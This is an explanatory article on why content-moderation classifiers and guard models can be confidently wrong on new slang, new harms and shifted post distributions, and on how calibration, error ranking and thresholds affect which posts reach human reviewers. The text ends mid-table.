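# Overconfidence of moderation models on new slang and new kinds of harm

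## How confidence scores decide which posts people review

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts break an online platform's rules and removing or restricting them. Large platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so they first run posts through machine-learning models. A model gives each of its decisions a number called a confidence score. In a process called routing, the platform uses this score to choose between acting at once and asking a human reviewer. An automatic decision is a decision to allow or remove a post that no person has looked at.

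*How We Review Content*, by two Meta managers, King and Gotimer (2020), says that Facebook's system may remove a post when it is "near-certain" of a violation, and that less certain cases join a queue for the review teams. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a reviewer. In June 2026 Meta said that 50% of its content review was automated and that it expected this share to rise by the end of the year, according to an Axios report cited in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026).

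Using scores to choose posts for review depends on a score meaning roughly the same thing from month to month, but the posts keep changing. People invent coded terms, which are words, spellings or emoji whose harmful meaning only some readers know. New kinds of harm appear, and platforms rewrite their rules. If a model misreads one of these new posts and still returns a confident score, no reviewer sees it. Most studies of new slang count right and wrong labels but ignore confidence, and most studies of confidence use fixed benchmarks, whose test posts stay the same.

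### The two-threshold rule

Moderation API is a company that sells moderation software. According to its documentation, the product by default allows posts that score below 50%, rejects those that score above 90%, and sends anything in between to a person for review. Customers can change both thresholds and use a chart of recent scores to see how a change would affect the length of the review queue.

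That chart matters because reviewers' time is limited. *QUEST* (2021), a simulator of moderation queues, was built largely for this reason. It treats effective use of reviewers as dependent on the thresholds chosen for each market and queue. Narrowing the middle zone, where people review posts, saves money on staff but leaves more decisions to the model.

Platforms use confidence scores in different ways. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, describes sites where a moderator sees every score and makes the decision, sites where only posts near the threshold reach a person, and small sites that delete every post scoring above a single threshold. The rule can also depend on whether users have reported a post. In the scheme set out by *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022), a reported post goes to a moderator unless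 the model is sure enough of harm to remove it. In the much larger stream of new posts, a post skips review if the model is sure enough that it is harmless. If the model mistakes an insult for a harmless remark, the post could therefore go unreviewed unless a user reports it.

A post in the middle zone may still wait a long time for review. King and Gotimer explain that Facebook orders its queue by how fast a post is spreading, how severe the harm would be and how likely a violation is. They add that its teams would become less likely to look at low-severity reports with small audiences. A user's report does not guarantee that a person will review the post either. Meta states that where its technology can analyse a reported post, it will automatically take action "or not".

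### Probability of harm and confidence in the decision

The number in the two-threshold rule is usually an estimate of harm, and it is easy to misread. A harm score of 0.03 looks like a low score, but it is a very confident "allow". If *p* is the model's probability that a post is harmful, and the model picks the likelier of the two labels, its confidence in that decision is

confidence = max(*p*, 1 − *p*)

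which gives 0.97 for a harm score of 0.03, and also 0.97 for a harm score of 0.97. Confidence in a yes-or-no decision cannot fall below 0.5.

Ranking posts by score or by uncertainty changes which ones people review. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared these two ways of filling a review queue. The first, a common practice, sends reviewers the posts with the highest *p*, the model's estimated probability that a post is harmful. The second sends the posts with the highest *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. Ranking by uncertainty gave the better combined result from model and reviewers, though in a simulation where reviewers never made mistakes. A post with a *p* of 0.03 would be at or near the back of the queue under either method.

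A rule can also use confidence directly. *UniGuard* (2026) tests a policy that decides automatically only when confidence is above a threshold and otherwise defers to a person or a stronger model. With the threshold at 0.9, this is the same as the two-threshold rule with cut-offs at 0.1 and 0.9. Moderation API's defaults are less symmetric. If its scores were probabilities, a post scored 0.49 would be published without review, at a confidence of 0.51, while a post scored 0.89 would go to a reviewer. Such a setting protects users from wrongful removal but leaves the site more exposed to harm that the model scores too low, and coded terms are designed to get those low scores.

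### Where the number comes from

An ordinary classifier, a model trained to sort text into fixed classes, computes a raw score *z* for each post and converts it to a number between 0 and 1 using the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Many newer systems use a guard model instead, which is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a safety policy. It writes its answer as a word, so the probability has to come from the raw scores of the candidate words. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the usual formula:

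*p*(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe))

With a raw score of 2.0 for "unsafe" and 5.5 for "safe", the formula gives a confidence of 0.03 in "unsafe". It uses only these two scores, so it ignores any probability the model assigned to other words. If the model assigned 20% to "safe", 2% to "unsafe" and 78% to other words, the formula would still give a confidence of 0.91 in "safe".

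The last source of confidence scores is the model's own statement. In *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark of moderation models, Hu (2026) asks each general-purpose model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10 along with its decision, then rescales the rating to run from 0 to 1. Stated confidence is available even when a company hides the model's probabilities, but it is coarse. If a model answers "9" for nearly every post, no threshold can separate those posts, and the platform must automate the decisions on all of them or none. The same problem appears in question answering, where *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that spreading out bunched scores let a model answer more questions at the same tolerated error rate.

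A model can have trustworthy word probabilities and untrustworthy stated confidence, or the reverse, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which signal looks better can depend on how a study compares them, even when the answers are identical. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide suggests using its category scores for routing and human-review queues, but Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services like this one out of their study because the services' scores cannot simply be read as probabilities. A platform that wants a score of 0.9 to mean a 90% probability has to check the scores against its own reviewed posts.

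### Calibration, error ranking and what is left after review

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of decisions that are correct. Of all the decisions a calibrated model makes with confidence 0.8, 80% are right. The standard measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts *N* decisions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin *B*, and averages the gaps by bin size:

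ECE = Σ (|B| / N) × |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

For example, 100 decisions might be split into two bins by confidence. The upper bin holds 60 decisions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 54 of them are right, for an accuracy of 0.90. The lower bin holds 40 with an average confidence of 0.70, and 24 are right, for an accuracy of 0.60. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy by its share of the decisions, which gives 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense caution that the ECE depends on the choice of bins.

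If the platform automates the upper bin and sends the lower one to reviewers, coverage, the share of posts decided automatically, is 60%. Selective risk, the error rate among those posts, is 6 in 60, or 10%. The six mistakes are confident errors, meaning wrong decisions with scores high enough to skip human review. An average like ECE can hide them, which is why *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) also measures the share of test items that a guard model gets wrong with confidence above 90%.

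Reviewers see the other 16 mistakes. Kivlichan and colleagues calculate the whole system's accuracy as the model's own accuracy plus the gain from review, which is the share of posts reviewed times the share of those posts the model got wrong. Here that is 0.78 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.94, on their assumption that reviewers are always right. If the platform had picked its 40 posts at random, it would have caught about nine mistakes instead of 16.

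A good pick of posts for review differs from a random one in its error ranking, which is how well confidence scores place wrong decisions below right ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one no better than chance. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use the perfect ranking as a benchmark. If a model is right on 78% of posts and ranks all its mistakes at the bottom, it could in principle automate 78% of posts with no errors.

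Calibration does not guarantee a good ranking. In the invented example below, two models make the same four decisions and differ only in confidence.

| Post | Decision | Right? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bus is late again" | Allow | Yes | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| "FREE PHONES, click here" | Remove | Yes | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| "Anyone selling a bike?" | Allow | Yes | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| An insult that uses a new nickname | Allow | No | 0.78 | 0.92 |

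Both models classify three of the four posts correctly. Model A's confidence scores average 0.75 and all fall in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8, so its ECE is zero. Model B's scores average 0.965, and its ECE is about 0.21. But suppose a reviewer has time for only one post and picks the one with the lowest score. With model A, the reviewer reads the complaint about the bus, the insult stays up, and selective risk rises from 25% to 33%. With model B, the reviewer reads the insult, and selective risk falls to zero.

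The contrast is extreme because the example has only four posts. A large sample with narrow bins would reveal model A's reversed order. A milder form of the problem remains however much data there is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that always gives 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help choose which posts to review. Real models also show this difference between calibration and usefulness for review on fixed benchmarks. Of the five models that Hu ranks, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest ECE, yet about a quarter of its automatic decisions are still wrong after the less confident half of the items has gone to reviewers.

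Model B's fault is the easier one to fix. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by one fitted number to make its confidence less or more extreme. For a two-way decision, this doesn't change the order of the posts. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that such rescaling does little for abstention, where the model declines to decide and the post goes to a reviewer, because it rarely changes the ranking. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, however, consider ranking less useful in deployment than calibration. Which matters more depends mostly on how the platform uses the scores. A platform that can review a fixed number of posts a day needs a good ranking, while one that relies on a preset threshold to keep errors below some level also needs calibration at that threshold.

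Selective risk also needs to be reported with coverage, the share of cases the model decides itself. *UniGuard* includes a version of its model that scored well on the decisions it accepted, but only because these were a small set of easy cases and it would have deferred most of the rest.

### Five ways the posts can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the content a model was trained or tuned on and the content it now classifies. For moderation, it helps to distinguish five kinds of change, illustrated here with invented examples.

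| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| A new word for an old harm | A marketplace bans vapes, and sellers start to call them "zibs" |
| An old word with a new meaning | Users of a forum start to call newcomers "pigeons" as an insult |
| A harm no category covers | A model trained on insults, threats and nudity meets advertisements for fake concert tickets |
| A rewritten policy | A film forum that allowed spoilers bans them from Monday |
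| A sudden rise in how common a harm is | After a flood, fake donation appeals grow from 1% of posts to 10% |

*Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of change. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(*X*), changes, but the correct label for any given input, P(*Y* | *X*), stays the same. In concept shift, P(*Y* | *X*) changes while the inputs look much as before. "Zibs" is close to pure covariate shift, since selling vapes was already against the rules and only the wording is new. The spoiler ban is the clearest concept shift of the five, because a post allowed on Sunday is forbidden when repeated word for word on Monday. "Pigeons" is also mostly concept shift, although the sentences around the word will probably change with its meaning. In practice, "pigeon" differs from "zibs" in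 that the word itself doesn't look unusual.

A model can miss a harmful post because it has no category for that kind of harm. If it scores only insults, threats and nudity, it can accurately give an advertisement for fake tickets three low scores, and the platform allows the post. In Hu's benchmark, for example, ShieldGemma, a Google guard model whose policy covers four types of harm, missed 50.2% of the harmful items in tests that covered a wider range. That figure is based on labels in fixed benchmarks and does not show how confident the model was when it missed them.

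The flood example fits neither of Tian and colleagues' pure cases. If fake appeals read as they always did and only their number has grown, a rise from 1% to 10% of posts multiplies the odds that any given post is harmful by (0.10/0.90) ÷ (0.01/0.99), or 11. A post with a well-calibrated harm score of 0.03 before the flood had odds of about 0.031. Its odds are now about 0.34, which is a probability of 0.25. Among 1,000 posts with that score, the platform used to let through about 30 fake appeals and now lets through about 250, with the same model and thresholds. The posts are still in the same order from least to most likely harmful, so the platform could fix this by shifting its thresholds if it notices the rise. Shifting thresholds may not be enough for a new code word, because the affected posts may be in the wrong place in the order.

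Real events mix these changes. A flood can bring new phrases and an emergency rule along with the extra fraud.

### Unfamiliar posts and disputed posts

A score near 0.5 can have two different causes. Kivlichan and colleagues distinguish data uncertainty, which arises when people interpret the same comment or guidelines differently, from model uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's training data, such as new words and misspellings. More training data can reduce model uncertainty but not data uncertainty.

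If three of five experienced moderators would remove a sarcastic joke about a politician, a harm score of 0.6 accurately reflects their disagreement, and a better model should not be much more certain. But everyone who knows the word "zibs" agrees about the advertisement, so the uncertainty there comes from the model, and a few labelled examples might remove it.

A platform cannot distinguish these situations using a single score. Suppose it trains five copies of a model and averages their harm scores. On the joke, all five return 0.5. On the advertisement, they return 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Both averages are 0.5, so both posts go to review, and the only sign that the advertisement is the unfamiliar one is the spread among its scores. It is also quite possible that all five copies return 0.03 on the advertisement, and then nobody reviews it.

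The two posts need different kinds of review. The joke needs a reviewer, or perhaps several, to judge where the policy draws its line, and there should be a right of appeal. The advertisement needs a reviewer who knows the word, and the model then needs to be updated. A platform can promise human review without specifying which kind a post will get. *Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026), a review of research on shared human and machine moderation, found that definitions of a "human in the loop" vary considerably between disciplines, as do the systems that platforms build under that name. A moderator who has never seen the word "zibs" will probably approve the advertisement. Meta's technology, for one, learns from its reviewers' decisions, so that mistake can become a training example.

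## Why a model can be sure about content it has never seen

A marketplace's model might give an advertisement for "zibs", the invented code word for vapes, a harm score of 0.03. Its confidence in "allow" is then 0.97, even though the word was not in its training data. Such a score can occur without a bug, because of how classifiers compute probabilities, how they break up words, or how rare harmful posts are.

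### Probabilities over a fixed list of labels

A classifier divides a total probability of one among a fixed set of labels, even when a post fits none of them, so some label still comes first. *Towards Open Set* (Bendale, 2016) points out that most recognition systems assume a closed world, in which the designers know every category in advance. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) adds that if an item's true label is missing from the classifier's list, any label it assigns is wrong. The classifier should abstain on such items, but most research on abstention assumes that the data stay the same after launch.

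Converting raw scores to probabilities also discards how strong the evidence was, because the formula for guard models depends only on the difference between the two scores. Raw scores of 5.5 for "safe" and 2.0 for "unsafe" give a confidence of 0.97, and so do scores of −2.5 and −6.0, even though neither label fits well in the second case.

*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) measured how confident four language models were when classifying medical texts about complaints, such as migraine, that belonged to none of the six available classes. The ideal response spreads the probability evenly across the classes, which gives an entropy (a measure of spread) of 2.58 bits. Probabilities computed from the models' raw scores had an entropy of only 1.0 to 2.1 bits. A model that put 84% on one class and split the rest evenly would have an entropy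 of 1.0 bit. Another way of computing the probabilities gave about 2.5 bits for the same models, so much of the misplaced confidence came from the scoring method.

A guard model that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" always has the correct label available, but it can still choose the wrong one because new harms often look like familiar harmless things. An advertisement for fake concert tickets, for example, reads much like one for real tickets. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, uses the term "familiarity trap" for this problem in image models, which tend to mistake new categories for similar known ones with high confidence.

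### Scores far from the training data

Moving away from the training data can even raise confidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built on the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every label's raw score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input by a growing number α eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, the top label's lead over the others grows linearly with α.

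With two labels and a lead of α, confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−α)), which is 0.73 when α is 1, 0.993 when α is 5 and 0.99995 when α is 10. Confidence rises because the input's numbers grow larger, even though the input is no more typical of its label.

The theorem requires that no two labels have identical slopes within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak requirement, and that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly cover images. It applies even less directly to language models, because their inputs come from a fixed table of vectors and they usually include steps that are not linear within regions. For moderation, the theorem shows that a model can be highly confident far from its training data, but it does not show that a new slang word will cause this.

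Their measurements on ordinary images are more relevant. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 0.949 on new photographs of the same kinds. On photographs of house numbers, where every answer was wrong, its average confidence was 0.800. This drop was too small to separate the two groups reliably. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the new animal and vehicle photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

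Hein and colleagues then trained a network to be unsure about random noise. Its average confidence on house numbers fell to 0.263. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs similar to the training data but from different categories, its average confidence stayed at 0.764, the same as the ordinary network's. New content was harder to handle when it resembled the training data, and an advertisement for zibs may differ from that data in only one word.

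### A new word built from old pieces

Many language models split words into smaller pieces. *HABERTOR* (2020), a paper on a hate-speech detector, describes a common method called WordPiece, which uses pieces that occur often in a large body of text. "Zibs" might become "z", "ib" and "s". The model has seen all these pieces many times, and nothing in its input marks the word as new.

Some splits are misleading. According to *Superbizarre Is Not Superb* (2021), the language model BERT attaches part of "bizarre" to "super" when it splits "superbizarre", which creates an association with "superb". *Evaluating Subword Tokenization* (2024) calls linguistically implausible splits "alien". *A Study of Slang Representation Methods* (2022) reports that BERT models typically split slang such as "bae" and miss key information as a result. These findings concern meanings and labels, not how confident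 the models were.

*HABERTOR* does credit splitting with better handling of deliberately misspelt abuse, presumably because a respelt insult can keep some of its old pieces. Splitting does not help with a word like "zibs", which shares nothing with "vapes", or when users turn "pigeons" into an insult, because the model already has a meaning for that word. *A Study of Slang Representation Methods* found the same difficulty with "sick", which can be a complaint or a compliment.

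Newer and larger models know more slang, but they still have gaps. In *CNeo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of new Chinese expressions, the strongest model scored 67.74% at writing definitions. When given a few examples in the prompt, models correctly answered a substantial portion of 1,058 items that three leading models had all got wrong. This suggests that the models often lacked information more than ability. These results measure understanding and, again, don't include confidence scores.

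The familiar words in a post can also hide the new one. "Zibs, ten each, collection only" looks like any other sale. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that anomaly detectors which rely only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies made up of new ones. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, propose that training contributes to the problem. It gives small weights to features that do little to distinguish the known classes, and so discards information that could have separated known from unknown. Their evidence comes from images. If the same happens in moderation, a model trained to separate insults from threats would probably give little weight to unusual nouns.

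### Missing evidence of harm

Most posts are harmless, and this alone can make a model confident about a word it does not know. Suppose 1% of posts are harmful, so the odds of harm before reading a post are 1 to 99. Under Bayes' rule, the model should multiply these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the post's wording occurs among harmful posts than among harmless ones.

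Suppose, using invented numbers, that "vapes" has a likelihood ratio of 500 and the rest of the advertisement is neutral. The odds of harm become 500 to 99, a harm score of 0.83. The model has no evidence about "zibs", the one word that matters, so the ratio for that word is 1. The harm score stays at 0.01, and the model is 99% confident in "allow".

This score is sensible on average. Most unknown words are things like brand names and typing errors, and perhaps 1% of the posts that contain them are harmful. The score is wrong for "zibs" because sellers chose the word for its lack of history.

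A platform could instead train its model on equal numbers of harmful and harmless posts. A post with no evidence either way would then score 0.5 and go to review, along with many ordinary posts. But those scores would overstate harm, because only 1% of posts on the real platform are harmful. After the platform corrected for that rate, the post would score 0.01 again.

### One code word among a million posts

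A hypothetical platform receives 1,000,000 posts a day, of which 2,000 are harmful and use a new term. If 85% of those 2,000 score below the "allow" threshold, 1,700 harmful posts go up without human review. This raises the overall error rate by at most 0.17 percentage points, which ordinary daily variation could easily hide.

ECE barely changes either. Each bin contributes the difference between its number of right decisions and the sum of its confidence scores, divided by the total number of posts. If 1,700 right decisions become wrong and their scores stay the same, ECE can therefore change by at most 0.0017. If the model was slightly underconfident before, the new mistakes could even improve its ECE.

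The model is wrong on all 1,700 of these posts, so if its average confidence in "allow" is 0.97, the gap between confidence and accuracy is also 0.97. A model can be almost perfectly calibrated on average and still be badly miscalibrated on a subgroup.

Rabanser and Papernot discuss a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy across many subgroups as well as overall. A practical test is to train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If it predicts them better than the first model's own confidence scores do, those scores are missing information about when the model is wrong. But the second model has to learn from known mistakes, and it has no examples of mistakes on posts about zibs until somebody labels some.

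### A sudden rise in harm

Calibration can also fail without any new words. In the earlier flood example, a rise in fake appeals from 1% to 10% of posts multiplied the odds of harm by 11. To derive this, let π be the share of posts that are harmful, *p* a calibrated harm score and *L* the likelihood ratio of the post's wording. Bayes' rule gives

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *L* × π / (1 − π)

If harmful posts keep their wording and harmless posts keep theirs, *L* does not change when the share of harm rises to π′. Dividing the new equation by the old one removes *L*:

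*p*′ / (1 − *p*′) = *p* / (1 − *p*) × [π′ / (1 − π′)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

The two bracketed terms together give the factor of 11 in the flood example. A post with a calibrated score of 0.10 had odds of 1/9. Its odds are now 11/9, a probability of 55%. The model still returns 0.10 for the post because its text has not changed.

The same formula gives the new thresholds. Suppose a platform wants to allow posts with a probability of harm below 0.5 and remove those above 0.9. During the event, it would have to set its thresholds on the model's old scores at about 0.083 and 0.45. An old score of 0.9 now corresponds to a probability of 0.99. Because its scores are too low, the model is overconfident when it allows posts and underconfident when it removes them.

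This correction needs a good estimate of the new share of harm, and it does little to help with posts that the model misread, such as the advertisement for zibs.

### The gap between a real and an ideal classifier

To separate the causes of such failures, Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a real abstaining classifier falls short of the perfect ranking described earlier. If the model is right on a share *a* of all posts, the ideal accuracy at coverage *c* is 1 when *c* is at most *a*, and *a*/*c* when *c* is larger. In the earlier example of 100 decisions, *a* was 0.78 and 54 of the 60 automatic decisions were right. With a perfect ranking, all 60 would have been right, so the gap is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10.

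They bound this gap by a sum of five terms, shown here with invented moderation examples.

| Term | Source of the gap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | The post does not settle what the right label is | A joke that divides experienced moderators |
| Approximation error | The model is too limited to learn the right rule | A simple model that cannot follow sarcasm |
| Ranking error | Some wrong decisions have higher confidence than right ones | An insult scores as safer than a complaint about a bus |
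| Statistical noise | The platform has a limited number of labelled posts | A threshold based on only 200 posts |
| Practical slack | Training falls short of the best fit, or the posts change | Sellers switch from "vapes" to "zibs" |

Halving the statistical term takes four times as many labelled posts. Rabanser and Papernot consider Bayes noise the only irreducible term.

The table is more useful as a list of causes than as a sum. With two labels, the formula for approximation error compares the probability that the model's decision is right with the probability that the label is 1. If 1 means "harmful", these probabilities are 1 and 0 when the model correctly allows a plainly harmless post, so the term takes its largest possible value even though the model made no mistake. On a platform where most posts are harmless, the bound is therefore too loose to estimate the size of the gap.

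When posts start using a new code word, confident mistakes rise above correct decisions in the model's ranking. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, the gap widened as the data moved further from the training set. They tested artificial data, corrupted photographs and cancer images from a different hospital system, and describe the classifiers as becoming "over-confidently wrong". These tests measured confidence directly, but none involved new language.

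### The limits of rescaling

With only two labels, temperature scaling keeps posts in the same order, so the classifier still makes the same mistakes at any given coverage. But it can move posts across a fixed threshold. A temperature of *T* raises the odds of harm to the power 1/*T*. For example, a platform that allows everything below 0.2 would allow an advertisement for zibs with a harm score of 0.047. The odds of harm are 0.047/0.953, or 0.049. At a temperature of 3, the new odds are the cube root of this, 0.367, which gives a harm score of 0.27, so the advertisement now goes to review.

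Every familiar post that scored 0.047 also moves to 0.27. For posts near this threshold, a temperature of 3 has exactly the same effect as keeping the original scores and lowering the threshold from 0.2 to about 0.015. Reviewers catch more harm because they read more posts, but the model is no better at selecting which posts they should read.

In practice, a platform fits the temperature to posts it has already labelled. If the model is well calibrated on those posts, the fitted temperature will be close to 1 and the advertisement's score will barely change. A fixed temperature also doesn't stop the growth that Hein and colleagues describe, because a lead that grows without limit still does so when divided by 3.

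With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change the order of items by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which item A has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and item B has 0, −0.1 and −3. At a temperature of 1, confidence is 0.58 for A and 0.51 for B. At a temperature of 3, it is 0.41 for A and 0.43 for B. Rabanser and Papernot expect few such swaps, because they require finely matched scores. In their image tests, temperature scaling improved ECE but left the gap almost unchanged, while averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most.

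### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction is meant to keep the error rate below a chosen level even if the model is poor. Suppose a platform has 99 labelled posts and wants to be right at least 90% of the time. For each post, it computes a strangeness score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The 90th smallest score is the cut-off. For a new post, the platform keeps every label whose strangeness score is no higher than the cut-off, and it decides automatically only if exactly one label is left.

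The guarantee requires the 99 old posts and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The new post's strangeness is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, leaving ties aside. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, so the correct label has at least a 90% chance of being kept. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the model because the argument uses only ranks.

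Suppose the cut-off is 0.6 and an advertisement for zibs arrives with a harm score of 0.03. The platform drops the correct label, "unsafe", because its strangeness is 0.97, and keeps "safe", whose strangeness is 0.03, so it publishes the advertisement. If sellers adopted the word after the platform had labelled its 99 posts, the old and new posts are not exchangeable, so the platform could get every advertisement for zibs wrong without contradicting the theorem. A sudden rise in harm also breaks exchangeability, even if the wording stays the same.

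Labeling a random sample of the new mix of posts would restore the guarantee, but only as an average over all posts. A platform with a million posts a day could meet a 90% target and still be wrong on all 2,000 posts that use the new term.

### When unfamiliar posts lower confidence

Unfamiliar input can also lower a model's confidence. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became less like the training data, networks' outputs often drifted towards a constant, close to the best prediction a network could make without the input. For an ordinary classifier, that prediction gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training data. With ten equally common labels, each gets 10%, the lowest confidence possible.

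They trace the drift to the later layers of the network, where unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals and left the fixed terms to determine the output. This fits the analysis by Tian and colleagues, in which a classifier's certainty depends on the product of the length of its internal vector for an input and a measure of how much more closely that vector points towards the top label than towards the labels in general. A shorter vector therefore means less certainty, unless it also points more distinctly towards the top label. The vector for a zibs advertisement, for example, might still point firmly towards "ordinary sale".

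Kang and colleagues found the drift across eight datasets. One was text, made up of Amazon reviews by people who had written none of the training reviews. The text result is weaker evidence than it appears, because they kept only the new reviews that the model got wrong, to make the difference larger, and a model may well be less sure of its mistakes even on familiar text.

They also report exceptions. Images deliberately altered to fool a classifier pushed its outputs further from the constant. One kind of noise in photographs of faces did the same, possibly because an age-estimation model mistook rough texture for wrinkles. People who try code words until one gets past a filter are also searching for inputs that fool a model, though with much cruder tools.

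This drift could be harmful in moderation. If 99% of the training posts are harmless, the constant is a harm score of 0.01, and a model that drifts towards it becomes more confident that a post should be allowed. Kang and colleagues did not test this case, but it follows from their description of the constant.

Researchers have shown that a different training goal can change what a network does by default on unfamiliar input. They trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns −3.5 on average, so abstaining is better. These networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while ordinary classifiers almost never did. The same rewards would not work on a platform where 99% of posts are harmless, because blindly allowing a post would earn 0.99 − 0.04 = 0.95 on average,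 more than the 0 for abstaining. The penalty for allowing a harmful post would have to exceed 99 before the model abstained by default and sent posts to human review.

Evidence from language models is mixed. *Caliper* (2026) altered causal-reasoning questions and measured the change in confidence. On questions about interventions, confidence fell two to five times more when the alteration made a model switch from a right answer to a wrong one than when its answer stayed right. For Qwen2.5-14B, the drops were 0.135 and 0.025 respectively. This difference helps rank wrong answers below right ones by confidence, but confidence that started at 0.99 would still be about 0.86 after the larger drop, and whether the wrong answer reached a reviewer would depend on the threshold.

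*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. If new slang is difficult for a model, this suggests the model will be overconfident about it. But neither study tested moderation, and the mechanisms above can raise or lower confidence. The only way to know how a particular model treats a new term is to measure its scores on posts that use it.

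## How well confidence picks out errors for human review

Fixed datasets of labelled posts show how often confident decisions are wrong on fairly ordinary material, and how many mistakes reviewers would catch by reading the least confident decisions first. These two measurements are the baseline for judging any effect of new slang or new kinds of harm.

### Overconfidence in guard models

In an early study of calibration, Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve public datasets, some containing prompts that people send to chatbots and others containing chatbots' responses. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, at 11.4%. Several models gave most of their decisions a confidence between 90% and 100%, so reviewers would have received few items if they were sent only decisions with confidence below 90%.

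Calibration also varied widely between datasets, so a platform could infer little about a model's calibration on one dataset from its calibration on another. Llama Guard, Meta's first guard model, had an ECE of 9.0% on a dataset from OpenAI and 68.1% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. An ECE that high almost certainly means the model called most of the requests safe with high confidence. WildGuard showed the opposite pattern, with an ECE of 33.8% on the OpenAI data and 6.3% on HarmBench.

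Calibration also varied with which chatbot wrote the text. Liu and colleagues divided a dataset of responses to jailbreak attacks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training, by the chatbot that wrote each response. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2, a relative of the models whose responses Meta used to train Llama Guard, and 49.4% on responses from another model, Solar. Liu and colleagues suspect that training a guard model on one model's responses leaves it less well calibrated on other models' responses. But Llama Guard 3 was worse calibrated on Llama 2's responses than on those of four other chatbots.

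Newer guard models are sometimes much better calibrated. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training Llama Guard models for robustness to rewording cut their ECE by 35–40% on one dataset, although their ECE was still between 0.23 and 0.29 after two variants of this training. In *Safety Reconstructed*'s tests, LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 0.0875. Qwen3Guard, one of the best classifiers in the same tests, had a considerably higher ECE and made more mistakes at a confidence above 90%.

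Guard models that reason in writing before they answer may be harder to use for routing. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares one with a guard model that returns only a label. The label-only model had an ECE of 4.3%, which fitting a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. The reasoning model put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, presumably because its written reasoning had settled the answer before it produced the label, so almost no post falls between two thresholds. With the false-alarm rate capped at 1%, the reasoning model kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

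### Errors left after reviewing the less confident half

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu measured error ranking as well as calibration. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks and asked every model whether to flag each one. About half the items are harmful. The full set includes insults aimed at minorities, prompts designed to fool a chatbot, and harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Six general-purpose language models averaged 94% confidence and were right 74% of the time. The table shows the results of sending the least confident fifth or half of the items to reviewers. The last column gives the share of each model's mistakes that remained in the automated half, calculated from Hu's error rates.

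| Model | Fitted temperature | Error rate, all automated | Error rate at 80% coverage | Error rate at 50% coverage | Mistakes that escape review at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
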